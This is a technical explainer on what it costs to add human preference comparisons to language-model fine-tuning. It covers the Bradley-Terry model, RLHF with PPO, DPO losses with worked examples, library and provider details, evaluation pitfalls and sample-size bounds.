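# The practical cost of adding human preference comparisons to language-model fine-tuning

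## How learning from comparisons fits into fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. It comes late in training, usually after two stages in which the model learns by imitation.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. At this point the model does little besides continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and what looks like part of an encyclopedia's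 calendar page.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. The team collects prompts with example responses, written by people or, more often now, generated by a stronger model. It then continues the same next-token training on them, counting only errors in the response. After SFT, the model answers in the expected format and stops when the answer is complete, which is enough for some purposes. Training on comparisons as well requires a new kind of data and usually new software.

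### Why teams collect comparisons

SFT requires somebody to produce the response that the model will imitate, and for some tasks nobody can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), from which the present method descends, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. One task was a backflip. Steering a many-jointed simulated body through a backflip by hand is hard, but anyone can tell which of two short clips looks more like one. For the standard benchmark tasks, contractors compared clips of one or two seconds and averaged three to five seconds per judgement. A new behaviour such as the backflip needed about an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

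*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for text, saying that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, calls judging far easier than generating. This is plausible, and probably right for a poem or the tone of a reply. But both claims are given as motivation, without measurements, and the timings from the robot clips do not apply to text. An annotator who chooses between two long technical answers has to read both and perhaps check them, which can take a lot of time even if writing an answer would take longer.

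The data also differ. An SFT example gives the model one response to imitate, token by token, whereas a comparison concerns whole responses and includes one to avoid.

### One prompt, from sampling to stored record

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. The team gives it to the SFT model twice, with some randomness in token choice so that the responses differ. One is the single word "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. An annotator sees both and prefers the longer one, as in the example from Lambert's lecture. The team stores the prompt, the chosen response (the longer one) and the rejected response (the single word) as one record. That record is one comparison, the natural unit for counting data and quoting prices.

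Both answers in this case are correct. The annotator preferred the more detailed one, and a colleague might well have chosen the other.

Annotators often give more detail than the training data keeps. Some interfaces let them rate how much better the preferred response is; Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. Other interfaces let annotators rank more than two responses at once. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Leaving ties aside, a ranking of four contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts could hold between about 200,000 and 1.2 million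 comparisons.

Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking are worth less than 36 on separate prompts because they overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the model they were training overfitted within a single pass over the data.

Annotators also disagree. Annotator agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response, was 72.6% (± 1.5 points) among the people who labelled the InstructGPT training data. Choosing at random would give 50%. Any method that learns from such choices has to treat each one as partly random.

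### From choices to scores

The usual way to do so is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns every response a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, r is the score of a response to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A is the longer answer about Paris, with a score of 1.5, and B is the one-word answer, with a score of 0.5, the difference is 1. Since e to the power −1 is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or roughly 0.73, so we should expect about 73 in 100 annotators to pick the longer answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

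The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would yield the same 73%, so a single score means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training works in the opposite direction, starting with the recorded choices and fitting scores that make those choices as probable as possible.

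The formula puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert mentions such circular preferences in his lecture, along with preferences that drift over time or depend on how the question is framed. The formula also implies near-certainty when the gap in scores is large, although people make careless errors at any gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which would lower the 73% above to 71% and cap every prediction at 95%.

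### Two routes to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate model, called a reward model, to score responses. To build it, the team takes a language model, usually one that has already had SFT, and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The team then trains this model on the comparisons to score each chosen response above the rejected one. The reward model is useful because it can score responses that no annotator has seen. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a language model of 175 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model at the larger size was sometimes unstable.

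Next, the language model answers new prompts, which need no labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The reward model is reliable only for text that resembles the responses in the comparisons, so without a constraint, hard optimisation tends to find text that scores well but that people dislike. The standard constraint uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model taken after SFT. The training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model.

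Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT, trained with this procedure, had a win rate of 73.4% against their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline. A win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge, here a human annotator, prefers a model's response to a fixed alternative.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same penalised objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For any set of scores, the best model under the penalty is known to be the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its score. DPO inverts this relation to write each score as the sum of two terms. The first grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. The second is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt, so it cancels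 when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A team can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons with a classification-like loss, using only the model, the reference model and the stored records.

Researchers disagree about how much quality is lost by using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert, reviewing later comparisons, puts reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but still advises most practitioners to begin with DPO or a similar method, because these methods are simple and the data often matter far more than the algorithm. That advice seems sound for anyone trying to limit costs, since running fewer models and generating no text during training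 may justify a small loss of quality.

### Who writes the responses, and who judges them

The two routes differ in where their responses come from. On-policy data are responses produced by the model in training or by a recent version of it. The PPO stage uses on-policy data because the model keeps answering prompts as it changes. DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed dataset. If the team's own SFT model wrote the responses, they are on-policy at the start but become less so as the model changes. Responses in a public dataset that come from other models are not on-policy at any stage. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model on the chosen responses alone and use it as the reference model, so that the reference is closer to the data.

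Whether on-policy data are necessary is unsettled. Lambert cites Tülu 3, a 2024 open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, as evidence that some responses should come from the model being trained. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on comparisons in which every chosen response came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, on the theory that the contrast between the responses matters more than their origin. The answer affects cost, because if on-policy data are needed, a team cannot buy comparisons once and reuse them for its next model.

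A language model can also decide which response is better, a method called AI feedback. According to Lambert, academic studies find these labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Judge models have biases, such as favoring long responses and text that resembles their own output. Some comparisons don't need a human or model judge. If a prompt includes an instruction to answer in lowercase, a team can sample one response with the instruction and one without it, then use a few lines of code to confirm which one complies.

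### Four kinds of cost

A team that already runs SFT takes on four kinds of cost when it adds comparisons, and they do not rise and fall together.

- Engineering changes. An SFT pipeline reads one response per prompt. A preference pipeline reads two and normally consults a reference model; RLHF also requires a reward model and text generation inside the training loop. Most of this is work done once.
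- Labels. The team pays for each comparison, in annotators' time or in calls to a judge model, and pays again if the data go stale.
- Compute. The unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor used for one hour. RLHF with PPO typically involves four networks (the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value function that estimates the reward to come), against two for DPO.
- Trials. These are the runs that a team discards while it looks for settings that work.

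The last of these is easy to overlook because a figure for the final run doesn't include it. For example, the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no clearly influential model came of it for several months. The models that then made DPO well known all depended on someone finding a lower learning rate, the setting that fixes the size of each change to the weights. The algorithm and the price of a label had stayed the same in the meantime.

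Choosing DPO over PPO saves engineering work and compute, but human labels still cost the same. AI feedback lowers the labelling bill and leaves the pipeline largely unchanged. Lambert includes compute, data and time when he calls RLHF far more costly than SFT, and the total would vary by team.

### Comparisons in the recipes of 2026

In 2022, preference fine-tuning was the main step after SFT, but it is now one of several. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's three steps to open recipes of 2024 that run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward in that last stage comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a program passes its tests. By 2025, with DeepSeek R1, this kind of training had become the central stage.

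Several 2026 recipes add distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Developers first train specialist models, each in its own domain. A single student model then answers prompts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists. The practice is spreading, but Lambert and Timbers list other recent models that don't use it.

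Human comparisons are still used where no automatic check exists. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers across 13 domains. The developers use preference-based rewards for document quality, which such verifiers cannot assess reliably. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1 likewise combines checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

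A team's costs depend heavily on which of these stages it already runs. If it trains on checkable tasks, it already has the loop of generating outputs, scoring them and updating the model, so a reward model is probably a modest addition to its software, and labels will be a larger share of the cost. A team that has only done SFT would have to build that whole loop to use PPO, but could avoid this by using DPO.

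## Changes to the pipeline, from code and documentation

A team that already runs SFT has most of what it needs for DPO: a data loader, a training loop, a way to serve the finished model, and a chat template (the fixed markup that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends). Manuals and example code are good evidence of the remaining work, because an engineer can run the code and check. They are weak evidence of whether the model improves, since a training run can finish with a lower loss and still make the model worse.

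For DPO the team adds five things, roughly in this order:

- a dataset of paired responses, formatted identically on both sides
- a reference model, or a stored copy of the log-probabilities it assigns
- the DPO loss
- a much lower learning rate, and one new setting, β
- a way to evaluate open-ended answers

PPO uses the same preference pairs and evaluation, but it also requires a reward model, a value model and a training loop that generates text as it runs.

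### Paired records

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in its open fine-tuning library TRL, describes a record with separate fields for the prompt and each of the two responses. In the smallest example, the prompt is "The sky is" and the responses are "blue" and "green". A team can store the data as plain text or as lists of chat messages. TRL applies the model's template to both sides of the comparison when the data is chat messages, but the team has to insert the markup itself when it is plain text.

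Both responses in a comparison must follow exactly the same prompt. If the two prompts differ, even by a system message or a stray line break, the terms that depend only on the prompt no longer cancel, and the model can learn to recognise the formatting difference and ignore the answers. Fireworks AI's *Cookbook*, a set of training recipes from a company that rents out computing for models, lists mismatched prompts as a common pitfall. The risk is probably greatest when the chosen responses come from one system's logs and the rejected ones from another's.

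### The reference model and the loss

The DPO loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The model in training assigns a response the probability π_θ, and the reference model assigns it π_ref. The logarithm of each ratio is a gain, which measures how much more likely the response has become, on a log scale, since training began. The software computes it by summing the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under each model and subtracting the reference model's sum from that of the model in training.

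Suppose that, partway through training, the chosen response has a gain of +2 and the rejected response a gain of −1. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The gains differ by 3, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is about 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554. At the first step both gains are zero and the loss is 0.693, so the loss for this pair has fallen slightly.

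TRL logs these quantities during training as "rewards", although there is no reward model. For this pair it would record 0.2 for the chosen response, −0.1 for the rejected one and 0.3 for the margin. It also logs an accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin.

The reference model never changes, so a team can compute its log-probabilities for a fixed dataset once, store them and take the model out of memory. TRL has a single setting for this, although the setting does not work with streamed datasets. Fireworks AI does it by default, and advises tying the stored values to a version of the tokenizer and the base model. If someone later starts from a different checkpoint and keeps the old file, training still runs and the loss still looks reasonable, but the gains are no longer meaningful.

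LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen. With the added weights switched off, the same copy can serve as the reference, so no second model is needed. But if the SFT stage also produced LoRA weights, switching off all of them gives the model from before SFT. A team in this position should check whether its software uses the model from before or after SFT as the reference.

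### Learning rate and β

DPO needs a much lower learning rate than SFT. TRL's default for DPO is 1e-6, against 5e-5 in Hugging Face's general trainer. *RLHF progress*, a 2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gave 5e-7 for Zephyr and Tülu 2, two of the open models that established the method. The Tülu 2 team used Zephyr's settings on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the first run at that size succeeded. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of its training service Tinker, suggests 1e-5 to 1e-6. The DPO values span a factor of twenty, partly because LoRA tolerates higher rates, so they narrow the search for a good rate, but some tuning is still needed.

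β is harder to get right from the manuals because they describe it in ways that seem to conflict. Hugging Face calls it the strength of the preference signal in one place, and elsewhere explains that a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. AWS's *DPO*, the guide for Amazon's SageMaker service, says it controls how strongly the model enforces the preference rankings. An engineer who read only that might raise β to get a larger change in behaviour, and would probably get a smaller one.

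A margin of 3 corresponds to about 95% confidence in the chosen response, and increasing it further reduces the loss very little. To reach that margin, the two log-probability gains must differ by 30 when β is 0.1 but only by 3 when β is 1, so a model trained with the higher β stops changing sooner and stays closer to where it began. SageMaker calls this setting `adam_beta`, which is easy to confuse with the unrelated beta settings of the Adam optimizer.

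### Whether DPO takes only a few lines

The 2023 claim comes from the same Interconnects post, which put the change at 4 to 6 lines for the loss function, plus some logging. In the complete DPO loop published by Fireworks AI, the loss calculation takes six lines. Four add up log-probabilities, one computes the margin and one computes the loss. The whole loss function, including its inputs and logging, has 17 lines. Storing the reference values takes 13 lines, the training loop takes 23, and starting and connecting the two trainers takes about 20 more. The code also calls a helper function that prepares each pair, but the guide doesn't show that function's code.

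The claim is therefore right about the loss, which is all the post applied it to. It underestimates the whole job by a factor of ten or more, unless someone else has written the rest. TRL's quick-start script, for example, is seven lines long, including two imports. A team that already uses TRL for SFT changes the trainer and the dataset, and may well have DPO running the same day. Most of the remaining work is preparing the pairs, choosing the settings and evaluating the answers, which the line count doesn't include.

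### Faults that the loss can hide

DPO's best-known fault is that the chosen response becomes less likely during training. In the worked pair, the loss depended only on the difference between the gains, which was 3. Gains of −1 and −4 also differ by 3, so they give the same loss of 0.554, although both responses are now less likely than at the start. Hugging Face says DPO typically works more by making the rejected response less likely than by making the chosen one more likely. Interconnects says it is normal for rewards to fall.

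It may be normal for both responses to lose probability, but it is not always harmless. Probabilities over all possible responses add up to one, so the probability they lose goes to other responses, which no annotator has judged. Those might be good paraphrases of the chosen answer or nonsense. The margin and accuracy curves look healthy either way, so a team should also plot the log-probability of the chosen responses and read samples when it drops.

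TRL offers several remedies among its 15 loss types. A team can add the SFT loss on the chosen response, which penalises a fall in its likelihood. One published mixture gives the DPO loss a weight of 0.8, the SFT loss 1.0 and a third loss 0.2. Another option divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens to counter the bias towards length. For noisy labels, a team can use a loss that includes the probability that an annotator picked the wrong response. The team must supply this probability, and Hugging Face's documentation repeats a recommendation of 0.1.

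Truncation can damage preference data without being noticed. By default, TRL limits the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens and cuts any excess from the end, so a 900-token prompt leaves 124 tokens for the response. If two long answers share an opening and differ only in their conclusions, the cut can leave two identical texts, from which the model learns nothing. If only one answer exceeds the limit, the model trains on a pair in which one answer is cut off and the other is complete. With images, truncation can remove the image itself and cause errors, so Hugging Face recommends setting no limit in that case. Counting the truncated pairs before the first run takes a few minutes.

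Custom code also has to reproduce small details that libraries handle. For example, TRL turns off dropout in both models. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so leaving it on would make the two models give different log-probabilities for the same response even before the first training update.

### Training the reward model

The PPO route begins with the reward model, a language model with a scoring head in place of its last layer. Its loss follows from the Bradley-Terry formula:

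$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right)$$

For the two answers about Paris, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is about 0.313. If the model had reversed the scores, the loss would be 1.313. The formula is the DPO loss with a learned score in place of β times the gain, so both methods can use the same dataset.

Training on rankings requires the data loader to keep all the comparisons from one prompt together in a single batch element. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfit when they shuffled the comparisons, and that grouping them by prompt solved the problem. With this grouping, the reward model also processes each response only once, however many comparisons it appears in.

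### One step of PPO

Each step of PPO begins with new text.

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every token it picked. Suppose one answer is the longer one about Paris.
2. The reward model scores the answer. Here the score is 1.5.
3. The reference model computes its own log-probability for the same answer. If the model in training gives −20 and the reference −22, the gain is 2. With a coefficient of 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.3. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.
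4. The value model has estimated what reward to expect for this prompt, say 1.0. The answer did better by 0.3, a difference called the advantage.
5. Because the advantage is positive, the update makes the answer's tokens more likely. PPO limits how far: with the common limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.50 gains nothing from rising above 0.60 in this step. The value model also learns to predict 1.3 a little better.

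Real implementations apply the penalty and use a value estimate at each token, and add the reward model's score at the last one. They then discard the answers, sample new ones from the updated model, and repeat.

Training updates two of the four networks and only runs the other two. The main model must also generate text quickly, which usually requires a separate inference program that receives new weights after every update. Some implementations need one fewer network because the main model also outputs the value estimate. An earlier version of the PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL did this, but Interconnects reported in 2023 that many successful industry recipes used a separate value model, which takes more memory.

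Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, has no value model. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. It still needs the rest of the pipeline. In Fireworks AI's own comparison, DPO computes the reference values once and needs no text generation, while GRPO computes them at every step and needs one or two trainers plus a running copy of the model to generate answers.

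### A worked pipeline without PPO

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 407* runs the full sequence on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model but differs from the classic recipe. Its preference model takes the prompt and both answers together and predicts the letter A or B instead of using a scoring head, so the SFT code can train it unchanged. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy (the model in training) generates four answers to each prompt. The preference model compares every pair in both orders, and each answer's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. That makes 12 comparisons per prompt and, with 256 prompts in a batch, 3,072 per step. The published settings include no value model and no KL penalty.

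The tutorial's loss curve is also easy to misread. The preference model's test loss falls from about 7 to about 0.7 in the first 40 steps, but a model that guessed between A and B at random would score 0.693. If the loss covers only the predicted letter, those 40 steps taught the model to answer with one of the two letters and almost nothing about which response people prefer. The slower fall to about 0.55 at step 600 reflects what it learned about preferences.

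### What the open libraries supply

DPO requires little engineering with the open libraries. TRL handles the chat template, tokenization, reference model, loss, LoRA and logging. NVIDIA's 2025 documentation for NeMo RL, its library for larger clusters, lists guides to SFT, DPO, reward-model training and GRPO. The library also includes a loader for the Tülu 3 preference dataset. That version's list of algorithms does not include PPO, so a team that wanted classic RLHF would have had to add PPO or use GRPO with a reward model instead.

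OpenRLHF and verl focus on the harder problem of orchestration, which involves placing the networks on a cluster, passing generation to a fast inference program and keeping the weights synchronized. The Allen Institute's open-instruct, the code behind its Tülu models, is useful mainly as a complete recipe to copy. With any of these, the team still has to configure the cluster, adapt the code to its own template and data, and diagnose cases where the reward rises but the answers get worse.

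The team has to supply the comparisons and define what a good answer is, because no trainer does either. It writes the instructions for annotators, builds or buys the interface, and chooses the prompts. It also has to keep test prompts out of training. Since one prompt can yield many comparisons, the team should split the data by prompt; otherwise the same responses appear in both the training and test sets.

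### What the commercial services offer

A team can also upload its comparisons and let a provider run DPO, but fewer providers offer this than a year ago. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 it did the same for most inactive ones. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on January 14, so a GPT-4.1 model tuned on the last permitted day would be usable for eight days. According to its guide to managed DPO, Fireworks AI has also stopped taking new jobs and directs users to the programmable service that runs the loop described above.

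Other providers still offer preference tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed DPO for GPT-4o and three GPT-4.1 models, but only SFT for open models such as Llama 3.3. Training on GPT-4o may already have ended, since Microsoft promised it only until the end of September 2026. Google supports preference tuning for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, as announced in the forum post *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists the limits, and its *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* describes the file format. Together AI, a cloud provider for open models, and SageMaker also offer DPO.

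| Service | New DPO jobs | How it stores a pair | Some documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | `preferred_output` and `non_preferred_output` | Text only; one final assistant message per side |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family; GPT-4o subject to retirement | The same two fields | At least 10 examples; files under 512 MB |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Two completions, with scores of 1 and 0 | Text only; 1 GB; 10 million examples; 131,072 tokens each |
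| AWS SageMaker | Open | `chosen` and `rejected`, as messages or plain text | 131,072 tokens; β from 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Together AI | Open | `preferred_output` and `non_preferred_output` | One assistant message per side |
| Fireworks AI | Through its programmable service only | Either pair of field names | The example recipe sets 4,096 tokens |

The formats hold the same information under different names, so a short script can convert between them, but mistakes are easy to make. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *The training data format of DPO finetuning for gpt-4o-2024-08-06*, a user reported that the service had rejected a training file, and someone who replied suspected that the fields were called "completion" where the service expected "output". A rejected file stops the job, but swapping the chosen and rejected fields produces a valid file that trains the model to prefer the responses annotators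 rejected.

Fine-tuning services' rules on format, length and billing affect which comparisons are worth collecting. Several services accept only a single final assistant message on each side, so the file can't include a comparison between two whole conversations. Together AI gives each response half of the context window in long-context LoRA jobs, which leaves 16,000 tokens per side on a 32,000-token model. Google bills for the prompt's tokens twice, because each response needs its own copy of the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt with two 200-token responses is billed as 2,400 tokens, twice the count for SFT on one of those responses.

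The providers agree that SFT should come first. Google Cloud strongly recommends one or two passes of SFT on the chosen responses before preference tuning, and Together AI expects the combination to do noticeably better when the data are unlike what the model has seen. According to OpenAI, running SFT first makes the DPO updates smaller and more stable. None of them publishes measurements with this advice, but it is consistent with how the loss works. For a team that already runs SFT, it requires one more run on data the team already has.

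### The loop for fresh comparisons

The changes described so far assume that the comparisons already exist. If the team wants on-policy data, it alternates between training the model and having annotators compare its responses. Thinking Machines advises starting from a model that already produces responses like those in the dataset. It suggests achieving this with a light round of SFT or by collecting comparisons on the model's own output.

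In the second case, the team freezes a checkpoint, gives it a version number and serves it. The team samples two or more responses to each prompt and shows them to annotators in random order. It then trains on the results, tests the new checkpoint against the old one and serves the new one if it is better. It usually updates the reference model too, and then needs to recompute any stored reference values. TRL can also update the reference model gradually during a run, but this doesn't refresh the responses.

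The cycle has an extra step with PPO. The reward model was trained on responses from an earlier checkpoint, so the team adds new comparisons and retrains it before resuming reinforcement learning.

Each record should include the checkpoint, sampling settings, template version, annotator and date, even though the trainer doesn't need them. With these fields, the team can later find every comparison made on an old model or by an annotator whose work turned out to be careless. Most training formats have no place for them, so the team keeps its own master file and exports from it.

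A DPO run on Fireworks AI doesn't deploy the trained model, so the team has to deploy each checkpoint that annotators will see separately. Fireworks AI also shuts down idle deployments, and the next request returns an error while the model restarts. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without use but keeps the model. Errors during annotation are a minor problem, but they are a good reason to generate the responses in advance.

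Some teams already have comparisons they didn't commission. Microsoft points to user logs and A/B tests, in which customers have in effect chosen between two answers. These records cost little and are often on-policy. But a click can reflect speed or layout as much as quality, and the two answers in a log often follow different prompts, so they can't be used as a pair.

### Evaluating open-ended answers

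An SFT team can get a rough idea of progress from the loss on held-out examples. DPO's accuracy and margin on held-out pairs show only whether the model ranks existing responses correctly. To evaluate what the model writes, a DPO team has to sample answers and have somebody judge them, which in Fireworks AI's workflow again means deploying the checkpoint.

Developers usually have a language model judge the tuned model's responses, which makes the method look better than it is when the judge also labelled the training data. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Tülu 2's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test judged by GPT-4, rose by 5 points in the first pass over the data and 4 in the second. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had rated, and the newsletter raises the possibility of contamination. Scores on a multilingual question-answering test fell sharply for both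 Tülu 2 and Zephyr, and neither the DPO loss nor AlpacaEval would have revealed the drop. A team should therefore rerun the tests it used for SFT, including those unrelated to preferences.

The Thinking Machines tutorial has a more extreme version of the same problem. Its win rate rises from about 45% to about 70% in 40 steps and levels off near 98% after 200, but the judge is the preference model that supplied the reward. The win rate therefore shows that the optimisation works, but people might like the answers much less. The tutorial also compares the final model with the pretrained one on only a single prompt, so any visible improvement could come from SFT.

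To find out what the comparisons added, the team should give its SFT model and its preference-tuned model the same unseen prompts and have people choose between the answers without knowing which model produced them. The annotation interface that collected the training data can also run this test.

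## How many comparisons are needed in theory

Statistical theory describes how fast a reward model's error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. It seldom gives the number of comparisons to plan for, because the formulas contain quantities that nobody knows before collecting the data.

For a single prompt with two fixed responses, the calculation is easy. Suppose 60% of all annotators would prefer the first response. If a team asks n of them independently, the standard error of its estimate is

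$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

A standard error of 2 percentage points requires n = 0.24/0.0004 = 600 judgements. A standard error of 1 point requires 2,400, because halving the error takes four times as many judgements.

Collecting 600 judgements for each of 10,000 prompts would take six million judgements. Teams often collect one judgement per pair of answers instead, which gives very little information about any particular pair. This works because a reward model applies what it learns from some prompts to others. If annotators prefer the more detailed answers about Paris, Lima and Oslo, the model can learn one weight for detail and apply it to cities that appear in none of the comparisons. The team then only has to estimate the weights, and their number doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

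### The main bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of d features. The features are numbers that describe the prompt and response together, usually the output of a language model's last hidden layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for the 70B model.

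Suppose a team fits the weights to n comparisons with the reward-model loss. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{error} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}$$

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. R measures the range of scores that the model allows, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

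Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features requires twice as many. The confidence level has little effect, because cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% only raises log(1/δ) from 3 to 7, which is small beside 4,096. The reward range has a much larger effect, since the factor 1/γ² is about 26 when R is 1, 490 when R is 3 and 22,600 when R is 5. The factor grows because when one response is far better, nearly everyone picks it whether the gap is 5 or 6, so the choice provides little information about the gap's size.

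Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(d/n) across problems of this type, so the dependence on d and n is inherent to the problem.

This bound is hard to turn into a budget because the result depends heavily on the constant C. With 4,096 features, a reward range of 1 and a target error of 0.5, the bound gives about 424,000 comparisons if C is 1 and about 4,200 if C is 0.1. An error of 0.5 would move a true preference of 73% to 62% or 82%.

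The usual large-sample approximation has no unknown constant. For score gaps near 1, the squared error is roughly 5d/n, which gives about 82,000 comparisons for the same target. But Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually occupy far fewer dimensions than the model has. If only 100 dimensions mattered, about 2,000 comparisons would be enough. The ratios are more reliable than any of these totals.

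### What the bound assumes

The features have to stay fixed, so only the last layer is trained. In practice, teams train the whole reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, so the features change too.

People's true scores must also be a weighted sum of those features. If annotators care whether a citation is real but the features don't encode this, more comparisons won't help.

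The theory assumes that choices are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the formula is wrong, training converges to the closest set of preferences that does fit it. In their simulation with 16 items, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the formula held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when it didn't. In the second case, some of the remaining error would persist with any amount of data.

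They also say the formula fits if, for a given prompt, the process that produces chosen responses is independent of the one that produces rejected responses. A team can partly control this condition, which may not hold if someone edited each rejected response to make the chosen one.

### The cost of label noise

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one with the same probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so annotator agreement A is

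$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 2A-1 = (1-2e)^2$$

Now take near-equal responses, where the true scores predict the right answer only slightly better than a coin. Let p be the probability, given the scores, that the first response is the right answer. An annotator then picks it with probability

$$q = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If p rises by one point, q rises by only 1 − 2e points. The Fisher information in a label is the square of that sensitivity divided by the label's variance. Near even odds, the variance is 1/4 with or without mistakes, so mistakes leave a fraction (1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1 of the information.

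At 73% agreement, about the rate among InstructGPT's annotators, the fraction is 0.46, and the team needs about 2.2 times as many labels as it would with perfect annotators. At 63% agreement, the fraction is 0.26 and the multiple is about 3.8. The multiple is larger for pairs with wider gaps. It is about 7 at 73% agreement when p is 95%, although such pairs carry little information to begin with.

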